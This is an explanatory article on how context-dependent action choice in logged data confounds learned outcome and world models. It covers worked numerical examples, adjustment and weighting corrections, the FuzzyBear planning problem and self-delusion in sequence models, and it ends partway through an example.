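# How context-dependent action choice in training data misleads learned models about what actions cause

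## How choosing actions by context distorts what a model learns

Models that predict the results of actions usually learn from records of past decisions. One model might forecast whether a patient will recover on a certain drug. Another might be a world model, which predicts how an environment, such as a robot's workspace, changes after an action. People use these models to compare actions before taking them, because trying every action costs money and can do harm.

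The people and programs whose actions were recorded chose those actions for reasons. Doctors, for example, give the stronger drug to sicker patients. *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (Liao, Ren and Yang, 2026) gives the example of driving logs, where unrecorded road or weather conditions can affect both a driver's decision to brake and the chance of an accident. A model fitted to such a log could easily treat braking as a cause of crashes.

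The behaviour policy, sometimes called the logging policy, is the rule, person or program that chose the actions in the training data. The context is the information the policy used to choose them. A model that has learned patterns in how the policy chooses will predict well as long as the same policy keeps choosing. It makes errors when somebody uses it to choose actions in a new way, which is normally the reason for building it.

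### Seeing an action and setting it

Causal inference distinguishes two predictions about an action's outcome. The observational prediction, P(y | a), is the outcome expected when action a appears in the data. The interventional prediction, P(y | do(a)), is the outcome expected when someone sets the action to a, regardless of the behaviour policy's reasons for choosing it. *Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Deng, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the difference with sailors and scurvy. P(healthy | fruit) is the probability of being healthy among sailors who happened to eat fruit, while P(healthy | do(fruit)) is the probability across the whole crew if everyone were ordered to eat it. If the fruit went mostly to officers, who also slept and ate better, the two probabilities will differ.

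Both quantities are averages over contexts, and a single factor separates them. Write c for the context, and suppose for now that c includes everything that influenced both the action and the outcome. Then:

P(y | a) = Σ_c P(c | a) × P(y | a, c)

P(y | do(a)) = Σ_c P(c) × P(y | a, c)

The upper line weights each context by how common it is among the cases that received action a, while the lower line weights it by how common it is among all cases. By Bayes' rule, P(c | a) equals P(c) × P(a | c) / P(a), where P(a | c) is the propensity, the probability that the behaviour policy takes action a in context c. P(y | a) therefore depends directly on the policy. Even if the drug's effect on each kind of patient stayed fixed, P(y | a) would change when doctors changed which patients they gave it to.

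A confounder is a factor that influences both the action and the outcome and that the model does not account for. A variable that confounds one model therefore does not confound another that receives it as an input. *Causally Correct Partial Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Rezende, Danihelka and colleagues, 2020) states that, for learned models of environments, any information about the environment's state that the policy uses and the model lacks acts as a confounder.

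### A worked example

A hypothetical dataset has 1,000 cases, such as patients or support tickets, half of them hard and half easy. The behaviour policy treats 90% of the hard cases and 10% of the easy ones. Treatment raises the chance of success by 0.1 in both groups, from 0.4 to 0.5 for hard cases and from 0.8 to 0.9 for easy ones.

| Context | Action | Cases | Successes | Success rate | Propensity of that action | Successes ÷ propensity |
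|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | Treated | 450 | 225 | 0.50 | 0.9 | 250 |
| Hard | Untreated | 50 | 20 | 0.40 | 0.1 | 200 |
| Easy | Treated | 50 | 45 | 0.90 | 0.1 | 450 |
| Easy | Untreated | 450 | 360 | 0.80 | 0.9 | 400 |

Without the context column, the success rate is (225 + 45) / 500 = 0.54 for treated cases and (20 + 360) / 500 = 0.76 for untreated cases. Treatment appears to lower the success rate by 0.22, although it raises the rate by 0.10 in both hard and easy cases. Nine in ten treated cases were hard, so the treated rate, 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.54, mostly reflects the success rate of hard cases.

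A model fitted only to actions and outcomes will therefore predict 0.54 for a policy of treating everyone, but that policy achieves 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.70. For a policy of treating nobody, the model predicts 0.76, but the true figure is 0.60. A manager who picked the option with the better forecast would stop all treatment, expect 0.76 and get 0.60, which is worse than the 0.65 the behaviour policy was already achieving.

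Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026) give a more extreme example in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*. A clinic assigns one of two treatments by age, which is rescaled to be spread evenly from 0 to 1. Patients at 0.8 or above receive treatment 0, and everyone else receives treatment 1. Patients recover on treatment 0 if their age is below 0.4, but on treatment 1 only if it is below 0.4 − Δ, where Δ is between 0 and 0.4. Treatment 0 is therefore better, but every patient who received it was too old to recover on either treatment. Its recorded recovery rate is zero, compared with 0.5 − 1.25Δ for treatment 1. If Δ is 0.1, the recorded rates are 0 for treatment 0 and 0.375 for treatment 1, while the true rates across all patients are 0.4 and 0.3.

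### Two ways to correct for the context

Back-door adjustment estimates an action's effect within each context and averages over how common the contexts are. It is the second formula above, put to work on data:

P(y | do(a)) = Σ_c P(c) × P(y | a, c)

In the worked example, hard and easy cases each make up half the population, and their treated rates are 0.5 and 0.9, so the estimate for treatment is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.70. For no treatment, it is 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.60. The name "backdoor adjustment" refers to the path it blocks, which runs from the action back to its cause and then forward to the outcome. Rezende and colleagues also give a version for policies that respond to context, which replaces the fixed action with the policy's action probabilities in each context and averages as before. For example, treating only the easy cases would give 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.65. The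 same fitted model of P(y | a, c) can be used for all of these estimates.

Inverse propensity weighting gets to the same place by a different route. It weights each record by one over its propensity, so that the data resemble those of a policy that ignores context. With n records, numbered i, the estimate is:

P(y | do(a)) ≈ (1/n) × Σ_i [1 if a_i = a and y_i = y, otherwise 0] / P(a_i | c_i)

An easy case that received treatment had a 10% chance of receiving it, so it counts ten times, representing itself and nine similar untreated cases. The last column of the table shows the result. Weighted successes total 250 + 450 = 700 out of 1,000 with treatment, or 0.70, and 200 + 400 = 600 out of 1,000 without it, or 0.60.

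With exact probabilities, adjustment and weighting give the same result because P(c) × P(y | a, c) equals P(y, a, c) / P(a | c). When the probabilities have to be estimated, adjustment requires a good model of outcomes in each context, while weighting requires a good model of how the behaviour policy chose actions. Weighting is easier when a program chose the actions and logged the probabilities it used.

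Weighting also has weaknesses. Rezende and colleagues point out that a weighted model must be refitted for each new policy, and that the weights vary greatly when the new policy differs a lot from the old one. Sequences of decisions make the variation worse, because the multi-stage version of the method, set out by Bareinboim and colleagues, multiplies the ratios from every stage. A record with two successive actions, each with a propensity of 0.1, gets a weight of 100.

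Both methods require overlap, the condition that every action of interest has a non-negligible propensity in every context of interest. In the worked example, half of the estimate for treatment comes from 50 treated easy cases, which is enough to give a standard error, the typical size of the chance error, of about 0.024. If the policy had treated 99% of hard cases and 1% of easy ones, there would be only five treated easy cases, and the standard error would be close to 0.07, which is most of the effect under study. If it had treated all hard cases and no easy ones, there would be no treated easy cases to average, and their weight would be one divided by zero.

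Yu (2026), in *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models*, lists the conditions under which the observational prediction, given the recorded history, equals the interventional one. Consistency requires that the recorded outcome of an action be the outcome that setting the action would have produced. Conditional exchangeability requires that, among cases with the same recorded history, the choice of action carry no further information about how the case would have turned out under each action. Positivity, the formal minimum of overlap, requires a propensity above zero for every action and history being evaluated. An empty cell in a table of the data can reveal a problem with positivity, but exchangeability concerns information the data leave out, so someone who knows how the decisions were made has to vouch for it.

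Weighting doesn't correct the bias when the context is missing. Bareinboim and colleagues apply it to their clinic without the patients' ages and get a recovery rate of zero for treatment 0, instead of the true 0.4. The same problem occurs in the worked example. Without the context, the only available propensity for treatment is the overall share of 0.5. Dividing the 270 successes by 0.5 gives 540 out of 1,000, or 0.54, which is the same as the uncorrected estimate.

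### Why held-out accuracy cannot detect the error

Machine learning developers usually check a model's predictions on a held-out test set, which is data they didn't use for training. If the held-out cases come from the same behaviour policy as the training data, the treated cases in both sets have the same mix of hard and easy cases. About 54% of the treated cases in the test set will succeed, and the model predicts 0.54, so it passes the test. It is also perfectly calibrated, meaning that its predicted probabilities match the observed frequencies.

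The test ranks the wrong model above the right one here. With success scored as 1 and failure as 0, the confounded model, which predicts 0.54 and 0.76, has an average squared error of about 0.215 on data from the behaviour policy. A model that predicted the correct interventional figures of 0.70 and 0.60 would have an error of about 0.241. A developer choosing between them by test error would reject the model that correctly predicts the results of treating everyone.

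More data of the same kind will not help either. A hundred times as many records would cut the random error around 0.54 to a tenth of its size, but the estimate would still centre on 0.54. Rezende and colleagues argue more generally that, without further assumptions, no amount of data or model flexibility will recover P(y | do(a)) from pairs of actions and outcomes when there is a confounder. Yu's analysis assumes that the learner has the exact distribution of the demonstrations and optimises perfectly, and the failure still occurs.

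Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-channel Uplift Policy Learning*, reach a similar conclusion from commercial practice. They study how to divide fixed marketing budgets between channels such as advertising and coupons on Taobao, the Chinese shopping platform, where business rules had set the historical budgets. They prove that a predictor can have zero error on the logging policy's data and still lead to decisions that fall short of the best available by a constant amount. They also show that a sequence of models can approach the true response curve in average error while the error in its slope grows without limit, for example when the models add shallow, increasingly rapid ripples to the true curve. Decisions about moving money between channels depend on the slope, and an optimiser will favour allocations where the model overestimates it. Liu and colleagues conclude that offline error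 and calibration cannot establish that an allocation policy is ready to launch.

Finding the error requires data in which the actions were chosen differently. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Counterfactual Environment Model Learning*, used simulation, where it is easy to generate data under any policy. A model fitted in the ordinary way had a small error on the behaviour policy's data and a much larger one under policies far from it. For robots, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?*, recommend resetting the system to the same starting point and executing different actions from there whenever the logs may omit something that mattered.

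### What random choice does

Suppose treatment in the worked example had been assigned by coin flip. Then 250 hard and 250 easy cases would have received it, with 125 + 225 = 350 successes, a rate of 0.70. The untreated half would have had 100 + 200 = 300 successes, a rate of 0.60. The unadjusted difference of 0.10 would then be the correct estimate of the treatment's effect.

In the formulas, the propensity no longer depends on c, so P(c | a) equals P(c) and the observational and interventional lines coincide. The coin doesn't have to be fair. Treating a random 30% of all cases would also work, with a little more noise in the treated rate. Unlike adjustment and weighting, randomization doesn't require anyone to record the context or even know what it is, because the coin flip is independent of the factors researchers have overlooked as well as those they have measured.

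Yu formally measures the value of intervention by constructing a family of problems with two actions. In the worst case, every learner restricted to observational data falls short of the best policy on these problems, but a single informative intervention allows a learner to match it.

Choosing actions at random can be unethical, expensive or inefficient, though. Bareinboim and colleagues note that researchers cannot ethically assign people to smoke, and they cite a median cost of $41,117 per patient in trials of drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration approved in 2015–2016. Rezende and colleagues point out that in complex environments, a policy that ignores its current situation seldom reaches the interesting ones, so it needs an enormous amount of data to cover them. For example, a robot arm that moves at random will rarely pick anything up.

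### Absent context, withheld context and lack of overlap

The same symptom, a model that fails once actions are chosen differently, can have causes that call for different repairs.

Sometimes the data omit the context, as when a doctor bases a treatment decision on how frail a patient looks but never records it. In the worked example, this leaves only two success rates, 0.54 with treatment and 0.76 without, which more than one world could have produced. In one world, difficulty affects both treatment and success, and treatment raises the success rate by 0.10. In another, all cases are alike and treatment lowers the success rate from 0.76 to 0.54. The records of action and outcome would look the same in both, but treating everyone would yield a success rate of 0.70 in the first world and 0.54 in the second. Yu proves more generally that two environments can have the same observational distribution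 but differ under intervention if the record omits a variable that affects both action and outcome. This holds even when every action occurs often.

When the data omit a factor that affects both the choice of action and the outcome, an analyst needs information from elsewhere to estimate the action's effect. An experiment is the cleanest option. Liao and colleagues instead combine several datasets and use both instruments, which are variables that affect the outcome only by shifting the action, and proxies, which are measured stand-ins for the missing factor. Instruments and proxies each require further assumptions. Without any of these options, an analyst may only be able to bound the effect by assuming a limit on the missing factor's strength.

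In other projects, the data include the context but the designer withholds it from the model, sometimes for good reason. Predicting every camera image that an agent will see takes a lot of computation, so engineers often build a partial model, which neither receives nor predicts everything the behaviour policy saw. Bareinboim and colleagues describe a two-stage treatment problem in which the behaviour policy relies only on the patient's recorded state. The condition of no unmeasured confounding holds if the policies under evaluation also take that state into account, but fails if they ignore it, even when the patients and doctors are the same.

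Withheld context is the easiest of these problems to fix because the context is in the recorded data. The designer can give the model the context and average over it afterwards. To keep the model small, the designer can instead use the context only to compute propensities, then use those to weight the training records. With the right weights, a model of the worked example that receives only the action will learn 0.70 and 0.60.

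Lack of overlap is a different problem. The context is recorded and the model receives it as an input, but the behaviour policy almost always takes the same action in a given context. In the extreme version of the worked example, the policy treats every hard case and no easy one. The data then show only that treated hard cases succeed half the time and untreated easy cases succeed 80% of the time, and at least three models fit those two rates perfectly.

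| Model | Effect of treatment | Forecast for treating everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Only difficulty matters | 0 | 0.65 |
| Only treatment matters | −0.30 | 0.50 |
| Both matter (the truth) | +0.10 | 0.70 |

Every factor that influenced the action is available to the model, so this is not, strictly speaking, hidden confounding. The data contain no treated easy cases or untreated hard ones, and the models differ only on those cases. The models fit the records equally well, so which one a training run produces will depend on the form of the model and the details of the fitting. *AnyGoal* (Nam, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem for world models trained on expert demonstrations, in which the situation largely determines what the expert does. Models that agree across the training distribution can disagree on new combinations of familiar situations and actions, and accuracy on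 that distribution does not show which is right. One possible result is a model that ignores the action and predicts what usually happens next.

Yu's theorem treats an action that the behaviour policy never takes as a source of failure separate from a missing variable, and the two need different remedies. Recording more about each case does not improve overlap and can reduce it, since finer contexts predict the action more exactly. More data from the same policy does not fix confounding, but it may help with overlap if the policy departs from its usual choices often enough to learn from. If each easy case has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being treated, 500 of them have only about a 39% chance of including any treated case. Weighting also breaks down when actions barely vary.

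A single dataset can have both problems. In Bareinboim and colleagues' clinic example, the records omit age, a confounder. Adding it would show that the drug was assigned by a strict age cut-off at 0.8, so no age group includes patients on both drugs. Yu and colleagues therefore set two conditions for inferring a causal effect from a robot's log: no unrecorded factor links the choice of action to what followed, and the log covers the actions in question. They consider both conditions plausible in fully instrumented simulators and many tabletop robot set-ups. They are much more doubtful about models trained on videos of people, where another model estimates the actions.

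### Three terms that authors use differently

Terms in this field are not used consistently, and the same term can refer to problems that need different remedies. Chen and colleagues use "selection bias" for a behaviour policy that favours certain actions in certain states. Because their model receives the state, their problem is one of overlap. In epidemiology, the term usually concerns who ends up in the study. *A potential outcomes approach to selection bias* (2020) describes the standard structural definition, in which the bias arises because entry into the study depends on a common effect of other factors, or on something further downstream from it. This could happen in a study confined to hospital patients if both the exposure and the disease make admission more likely. *On a Class of Bias-Amplifying Variables that Endanger Effect Estimates* (2012) finds that adjusting for an instrument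 amplifies the bias from confounding but does not change this kind of selection bias.

"Spurious correlation" is looser still. *The Sources of Statistical Bias Series* (2021) calls an association "spurious" when it exists only because of a confounder that nobody adjusted for. The worked example doesn't fit that definition, since treatment has a real effect and the confounder only reverses its apparent sign. Machine-learning authors often use the phrase for any pattern that holds in the training data and fails elsewhere. That includes patterns due to a nuisance variable, which has no effect on the outcome but is correlated with the action or the outcome in the training data. *Revisiting Spurious Correlation in Domain Generalization* (2024) cautions that a variable can correlate with two others without confounding the relation between them. "Confounding" is the most stable of the three terms,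 as long as the author says which model is missing the factor.

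## FuzzyBear and planning with a model that omits what the agent saw

FuzzyBear is a decision problem small enough to solve by hand. Rezende and colleagues built it to show how partial models, which are world models that leave out some of what the behaviour policy saw, can mislead a planner. An agent walks into a forest and meets a teddy bear or a grizzly bear, each with probability 0.5. It sees which bear it has met, then hugs the bear or runs away. The type of bear is a confounder, and the agent's model never receives it. The reward is 1 for hugging the teddy, −0.5 for hugging the grizzly, and 0 for running away.

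The agent plans with a model that predicts the final reward from the starting point and a sequence of actions, such as "visit the forest, hug". The model neither receives nor predicts the bear. Leaving out what the agent sees along the way does no harm in a deterministic environment, because the starting point and the actions determine it. In the forest, however, the bear that appears is random.

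### How the behaviour policy enters the prediction

The model learns from the agent's past visits. Write b for the bear and π(hug | b) for the probability that the behaviour policy hugs bear b. The average reward in the records of "visit, hug" depends on which bears the agent hugged:

E(reward | visit, hug) = Σ_b P(b | visit, hug) × E(reward | b, hug)

A hug cannot change which bear appeared. It is evidence about the bear, though, because the agent looked before hugging. Bayes' rule gives the strength of that evidence:

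P(b | visit, hug) = P(b | visit) × π(hug | b) / Σ_b′ P(b′ | visit) × π(hug | b′)

The policy π is now inside the prediction. The interventional prediction has no π in it:

E(reward | do(visit), do(hug)) = Σ_b P(b | visit) × E(reward | b, hug)

Suppose the behaviour policy hugs 90% of teddies and 10% of grizzlies. In 1,000 visits, the agent meets about 500 of each and hugs about 450 teddies and 50 grizzlies. Nine in ten hugs went to teddies, so the model predicts an average reward of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−0.5) = 0.85 for "visit, hug". An agent that hugged every bear it met would average 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−0.5) = 0.25.

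A bad behaviour policy causes the opposite error. If the agent had hugged 10% of teddies and 90% of grizzlies, the model would predict −0.35 for hugging, and a planner would run from every bear.

Rezende and colleagues suggest that a model could wrongly learn that leaving the hospital makes people healthier. Hospitals discharge patients who have recovered, so discharge is a sign of good health, just as a hug is a sign of a teddy.

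### Staying home for 0.6

A second version of the problem, AvoidFuzzyBear, lets the agent stay at home for a guaranteed reward of 0.6. Staying home is the right choice, because even an agent that hugs every teddy and runs from every grizzly earns only 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5 on average in the forest.

A planner using the model from the 90/10 policy expects 0.85 from going to the forest and 0.6 from staying home, so it goes to the forest. If the agent then hugs the first bear it meets, as planned, it earns 0.25 on average. If it looks at the bear and decides again, it can earn up to 0.5, which is still less than the 0.6 from staying home.

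The forest looks better than home whenever teddies make up more than about 73% of the bears hugged, meaning the policy hugs teddies more than 2.75 times as often as grizzlies. Any reasonably competent agent will exceed that ratio. Adding random actions to the data reduces the error only slowly. If an agent acts at random a fraction ε of the time and perfectly otherwise, the model predicts a reward of 1 − 0.75ε for "visit, hug". The planner would choose to stay home only if more than about 53% of the agent's actions were random.

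Some sequence models make a similar mistake for a different reason. The Decision Transformer, for example, chooses actions that tend to go with a high total reward. In AvoidFuzzyBear, only the forest ever gives a reward of 1, so a model conditioned on a reward of 1 chooses the forest, even if every action in the training data was random. *You Can't Count on Luck* (2022) shows that more data and larger models cannot fix this. It replaces the rewards achieved with expected rewards, so that a lucky run is no longer treated as a good decision.

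### Why setting the actions blindly is not the best plan

A planner using the interventional predictions, 0.25 for hugging and 0 for running, would correctly stay home in AvoidFuzzyBear. But it would undervalue the forest, where an agent that looks first can get 0.5. If the reward for staying home were 0.4, the planner would wrongly stay there.

The predictions are causally correct, but only for an agent that commits to both actions before it meets the bear. Engineers call such a plan open-loop. A closed-loop plan lets later actions depend on what has happened by then. *Sophisticated Policies from Epistemic Priors* (2026) gives the example of a short route on which an obstacle blocks either the left or the right passage. "Enter, then go left" and "enter, then go right" are both risky. The agent could avoid that risk by entering and then taking whichever passage is open, but a planner that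 scores only fixed sequences never evaluates this option.

Collecting the training data with a policy that ignores the bear would therefore fix the bias but not this problem. The planner needs a model that lets it react to events, preferably one that doesn't have to generate the whole scene.

### Recording the intended action

Rezende and colleagues' repair relies on a convenient fact about artificial agents: their designers control how they turn observations into actions. The designer can pick a variable z through which everything the agent has seen must pass on its way to the action. Once the model knows z, the action carries no further information about the bear, so z can serve for back-door adjustment. The simplest choice is the action the agent intended before any random exploration:

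1. The agent looks at the bear and forms an intention, z.
2. It usually carries out the intention, but with a small probability ε it picks an action at random. The log keeps both the intention and the action taken.
3. The model learns to predict the intention from the starting point and whatever came earlier, and to predict the reward from the intention and the action together.
4. During planning, the model draws an intention from its predictions, the planner chooses an action in response, and the model predicts the reward.

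With the 90/10 policy, the agent intends to hug on half of its visits. The corrected model learns these values:

| Intention | Probability | Chance the bear is a teddy | Reward for hugging | Reward for running |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hug | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.85 | 0 |
| Run | 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.35 | 0 |

Hugging regardless of the intention gives 0.5 × 0.85 + 0.5 × (−0.35) = 0.25, which is the correct interventional value. The best plan in the forest is to follow the intention, which gives 0.5 × 0.85 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.425, the same as the behaviour policy earned there. This is less than the 0.6 for staying home, so the planner stays home.

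The −0.35 in the table comes entirely from visits when the agent meant to run but hugged by accident. Without exploration there would be no such visits, and the model's prediction for them would be arbitrary. This is the overlap condition applied to the intention. The experiments on small problems used ε = 0.01. With two actions, an agent that intends to run will hug once in 200 such visits, or two or three times in 1,000 forest visits overall. A smaller ε would increase the amount of data needed to learn the prediction without changing its correct value.

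### Which variable to record

The intended action is a rough summary of what the agent saw. Another option is to record the probability the policy assigned to each action. Under the 90/10 policy, the probability of hugging is 0.9 in front of a teddy and 0.1 in front of a grizzly, so it identifies the bear. A planner that conditions on these probabilities can reach the full 0.5, compared with 0.425 when it conditions on the intended action. But the model then has to predict a list of probabilities, which is harder than predicting one of two intentions.

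| Recorded variable | Advantage | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No extra modelling | Correct only if the policy ignored its situation, and allows only fixed sequences |
| Intended action | Few possible values, so it is easy to predict and search over | May reveal little about the situation |
| Action probabilities | Can distinguish situations in which the same action was likely | Continuous, so awkward for a tree search |
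| Agent's full internal state | Can be very informative about the future | Hard to predict, slow to simulate and full of irrelevant detail |

Designers can also combine these, for instance by adding a low-resolution version of the camera image to the intended action. Tree searches need a small number of branches, so Rezende and colleagues tried sorting observations or action probabilities into clusters and using the cluster's number as z. This is only an approximation, because some of the confounding remains if two situations that the policy treats differently fall into the same cluster.

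### What happened in the experiments

To remove training error from the comparison, Rezende and colleagues first generated 500 random behaviour policies for FuzzyBear and calculated the model that each policy's data would produce if learning were perfect. The uncorrected model's forecast became less realistic as the behaviour policy improved. For data from a perfect policy, it predicted a reward of 1, twice the most any policy can earn.

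The corrected model, which uses the intended action, never overestimated what the agent could achieve, and planning with it never did worse than the behaviour policy. When the behaviour policy was good, the planner did what the agent intended. When the policy was random, the intentions were uninformative, so the planner picked the best fixed action. When the policy was bad, the planner did the opposite of what the agent intended. For example, a policy that hugs 10% of teddies and 90% of grizzlies earns −0.175, but reversing its intentions earns 0.425. In AvoidFuzzyBear, planning with the corrected model favoured staying home whatever the behaviour policy, while the uncorrected model gave over-optimistic values and planning with it sent the agent to the forest.

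They also tested models learned from data. In one experiment, they trained the agent's new policy entirely on runs simulated by the model. The model's training data came from an agent that went to the forest half the time and, once there, acted correctly with probability 0.9, as in the 90/10 policy above. Across 50 runs, the policy trained in the uncorrected model earned less than 0.6, while the model predicted more than 0.6. With the corrected model, the agent earned the optimal reward, as the model predicted.

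The next tests used tree search, in which a planner looks ahead through possible actions and events. The simplest version, expectimax, averages over chance events and takes the best of the agent's choices. On AvoidFuzzyBear, a search three levels deep is enough: the agent chooses whether to go, chance produces an intention, and the agent chooses what to do. Of the models tested, only the uncorrected one failed, because the planner using it consistently chose the forest.

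MiniPacman, a small version of the arcade game with randomly moving ghosts, was a harder test. Rezende and colleagues trained all the models on data from one fixed, already competent policy, so that differences in exploration could not explain the results. Planning with the uncorrected model yielded visibly less reward than planning with the corrected one, both with expectimax and with Monte Carlo tree search, which builds its tree selectively through repeated simulations. With Monte Carlo tree search, the corrected model produced a much better policy than the one that had supplied the data, which is what people build such models to do.

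In the last experiment, which used images, an agent walked down a corridor in a T-shaped 3D maze with food placed at random on the left or the right. A trained agent sees the food and turns towards it, so in the data a turn usually leads to food. The researchers gave each model the first three frames of an episode and had it generate the rest using the real agent's actions. Those frames don't show which side the food is on, so food should appear in about half of the generated runs. It did with the corrected model, which used action probabilities as z, but the uncorrected model produced food too often. When the researchers gave the corrected model the real agent's recorded probabilities instead of letting it generate them, food appeared consistently, as it should have, because those probabilities revealed the food's location.

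The correction stopped working later in training. The earlier results came from shortly after the agent mastered the maze, at 15–20 million frames, when its choices were still somewhat random. As the policy became more deterministic, the corrected model also began to produce too much food. The agent now almost never turned away from food, so the data had few examples that could separate the effect of turning from the agent's reason for turning. Rezende and colleagues say that continued random exploration would avoid this.

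### Why MuZero suffers less

MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, uses a partial model of the kind that fails in the forest. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) contrasts it with its predecessor AlphaZero, which searched ahead using the exact rules of the game. MuZero instead searches using a learned model that predicts rewards, values and likely moves. It still did surprisingly well on the random environments in Rezende and colleagues' tests, and they examined its search trees to find out why.

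Besides predicting the outcomes of complete action sequences, MuZero estimates the value of "visit the forest" alone, before any decision to hug. That estimate is correct for the policy that produced the data, because the agent has not yet reacted to a bear. With the 90/10 policy it would be 0.425, low enough to make the search less likely to explore the forest at all. MuZero's learned move probabilities have a similar effect if the agent usually stays home.

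If the search does enter the forest, it averages the values it finds along the way, so the correct 0.425 partly offsets the inflated 0.85. Averaging helps less as the number of simulations grows and values from deeper in the tree come to dominate. Adding chance events to the search also helps, because it makes the tree wider and shallower, so the program relies more on the early, correct estimate. These features reduce the error, but the model is still wrong about hugging.

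Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025) proved in *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* that a deterministic model can be sufficient for decisions one step ahead even in a random environment, which fits with MuZero's accurate value for "visit". They also found that making the model random is not enough, because the usual MuZero training objective then favours models with too little variation and must itself be corrected.

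A later version, Stochastic MuZero, represents chance explicitly. *On Reinforcement Learning for the Game of 2048* (2022) describes how it learns a small code for each random event and searches over those codes. The paper reports an average score of about 510,000 in 2048, a puzzle in which a new tile appears at random after every move. The tile corresponds to the bear, since the player sees it before choosing the next move. A code that captures the tile would serve as z, but the method doesn't guarantee that a code will capture everything a policy reacts to.

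### What the repair leaves open

The corrected model can evaluate only policies that base their choices on the starting point, earlier actions and the recorded variable z. If z is the intended action, the planner can choose to override an intention to hug, but it can't predict what would happen if the agent were better at recognising bears. To find that out, the designer has to run the improved agent, collect new data and retrain the model. A model that generates complete observations doesn't have this restriction, but its simulations are much slower.

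Rezende and colleagues also limit their claim to changes in the policy. If someone releases more grizzlies into the forest, the corrected model will be wrong too. A planner can also still do badly by choosing actions that the data barely cover. Yu distinguishes between identifying an action's effect where there are data and predicting accurately under a policy optimised against the model. He recommends planners that stay close to the data or allow for the model's uncertainty.

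Work since 2025 has found the same bias in a popular method for training robots. *Decoupled Q-Chunking* (Li, Park and Levine, 2025) examines programs that learn the value of a short sequence of actions, or "chunk", as a unit. In the training data, the later actions in a chunk responded to what happened after the earlier ones, but the value estimate ignores those events. Li and colleagues describe this as a special case of unobserved confounding.

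Li and colleagues measure the problem by how much the outcomes would change if an agent replayed the recorded actions blindly, ignoring what it saw. In FuzzyBear with the 90/10 policy, the agent faces a teddy in 90% of the recorded "visit, hug" sequences but would face one in only 50% of blind replays, a gap of 0.4. They prove an upper limit on the error in the estimated value of replaying the data's action sequences, based on the average size of this gap, and show that some problems reach the limit exactly.

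The average gap is small when the environment is nearly deterministic. If each step follows a fixed rule except one time in a thousand, their bound on the gap for a five-action sequence is about 0.012. But a small average doesn't make the learned policy safe, because a rare sequence that succeeded through luck can look as good as one that succeeds reliably, and a planner that searches for the highest value will pick it. Guaranteeing a safe policy requires the gap to be small for every sequence in the data.

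Li and colleagues' program learns the value of long action sequences but carries out only the first part of one before observing again. They don't record an extra variable. On a simulated task in which a robot arm rearranges four cubes, the program succeeded 92% of the time, compared with 35% for the best version that executed whole sequences. Shorter sequences are also easier to learn to produce, so the gain can't all be credited to less bias.

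Looking again would help in FuzzyBear, where the agent could abandon its plan to hug when it meets a grizzly. It wouldn't keep the agent at home in AvoidFuzzyBear, because the inflated 0.85 has already led the agent to leave by the time a bear appears. Li and colleagues call this kind of trap a stochastic shortcut, meaning an unlikely path whose reward is much higher than the best policy's expected reward. One of their guarantees for acting and looking again holds only if the environment contains no large shortcuts.

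Other recent work addresses cases where designers have less control over the data. *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations* (2026) conditions on the full recorded history of states and actions, which is enough if that history accounts for the demonstrators' hidden intentions. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Under Confounding* (Venkatesh and Malikopoulos, 2025) addresses the case where the context was not recorded at all. It uses proxy variables to recover the expected rewards and build a substitute model for planning, which works only if the proxies carry enough information about the missing context.

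## The prize-or-frog problem and models that treat their own actions as evidence

In FuzzyBear, a planner picks actions by searching through a model's predictions. Many systems have no separate planner. A language model, or a robot controller trained to imitate people, learns to predict the next item in a recorded sequence and then acts by carrying out its prediction. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) showed in *Shaking the foundations* that such a model can treat its own choices as information about the world, which they call self-delusion.

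The smallest example has two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog, with both arrangements equally likely. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A sequence model learns from records of which box the expert opened and what was inside, but the records omit what the expert knew.

Before the expert moves, the model gives each box a probability of 0.5. Once the expert has opened a box, the model predicts a prize with certainty and is always right.

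When the model chooses, it still gives each box a probability of 0.5, so it picks one at random. The program writes that pick into the history where the expert's choice used to be, and the model again predicts a prize with certainty, although the true chance is one half.

### The two posteriors

Write θ for the location of the prize, a for the box opened and o for what was inside. If the model conditions on its own action, as it would on the expert's, Bayes' rule gives:

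P(θ | a) = P(θ) × P(a | θ) / Σ_θ′ P(θ′) × P(a | θ′)

The expert never opens the wrong box, so P(a | θ) is 1 when the prize is in box a and 0 otherwise. Conditional on the action, the prize is therefore in the opened box with probability 1.

But the model chose without knowing θ. Its probability of picking box a, written Q(a), is therefore the same in both arrangements, and it cancels:

P(θ | do(a)) = P(θ) × Q(a) / Σ_θ′ P(θ′) × Q(a) = P(θ) = 0.5

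Averaging over the two locations gives a 0.5 chance of a prize, which is correct. After the box is open, the two calculations become:

P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) × P(a | θ) × P(o | θ, a)

P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) × P(o | θ, a)

They differ only in P(a | θ), the expert's propensity. An agent can learn about the boxes from what its action led to, but not from the fact that it took the action.

The correction requires knowing the order of events. If a host waited to see which box the player picked and then put the prize there, opening a box would determine where the prize was, and the model's certainty would be justified. The records of boxes and prizes would look the same in both games.

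### A losing choice that looks better each time

The problem doesn't depend on certainty, which only makes the example more extreme. Suppose the expert picks the right box 90% of the time, choosing independently each round while the right box stays the same. The right box gives a prize with probability 0.8 and the wrong one with probability 0.2. The model picks box 1 and gets nothing.

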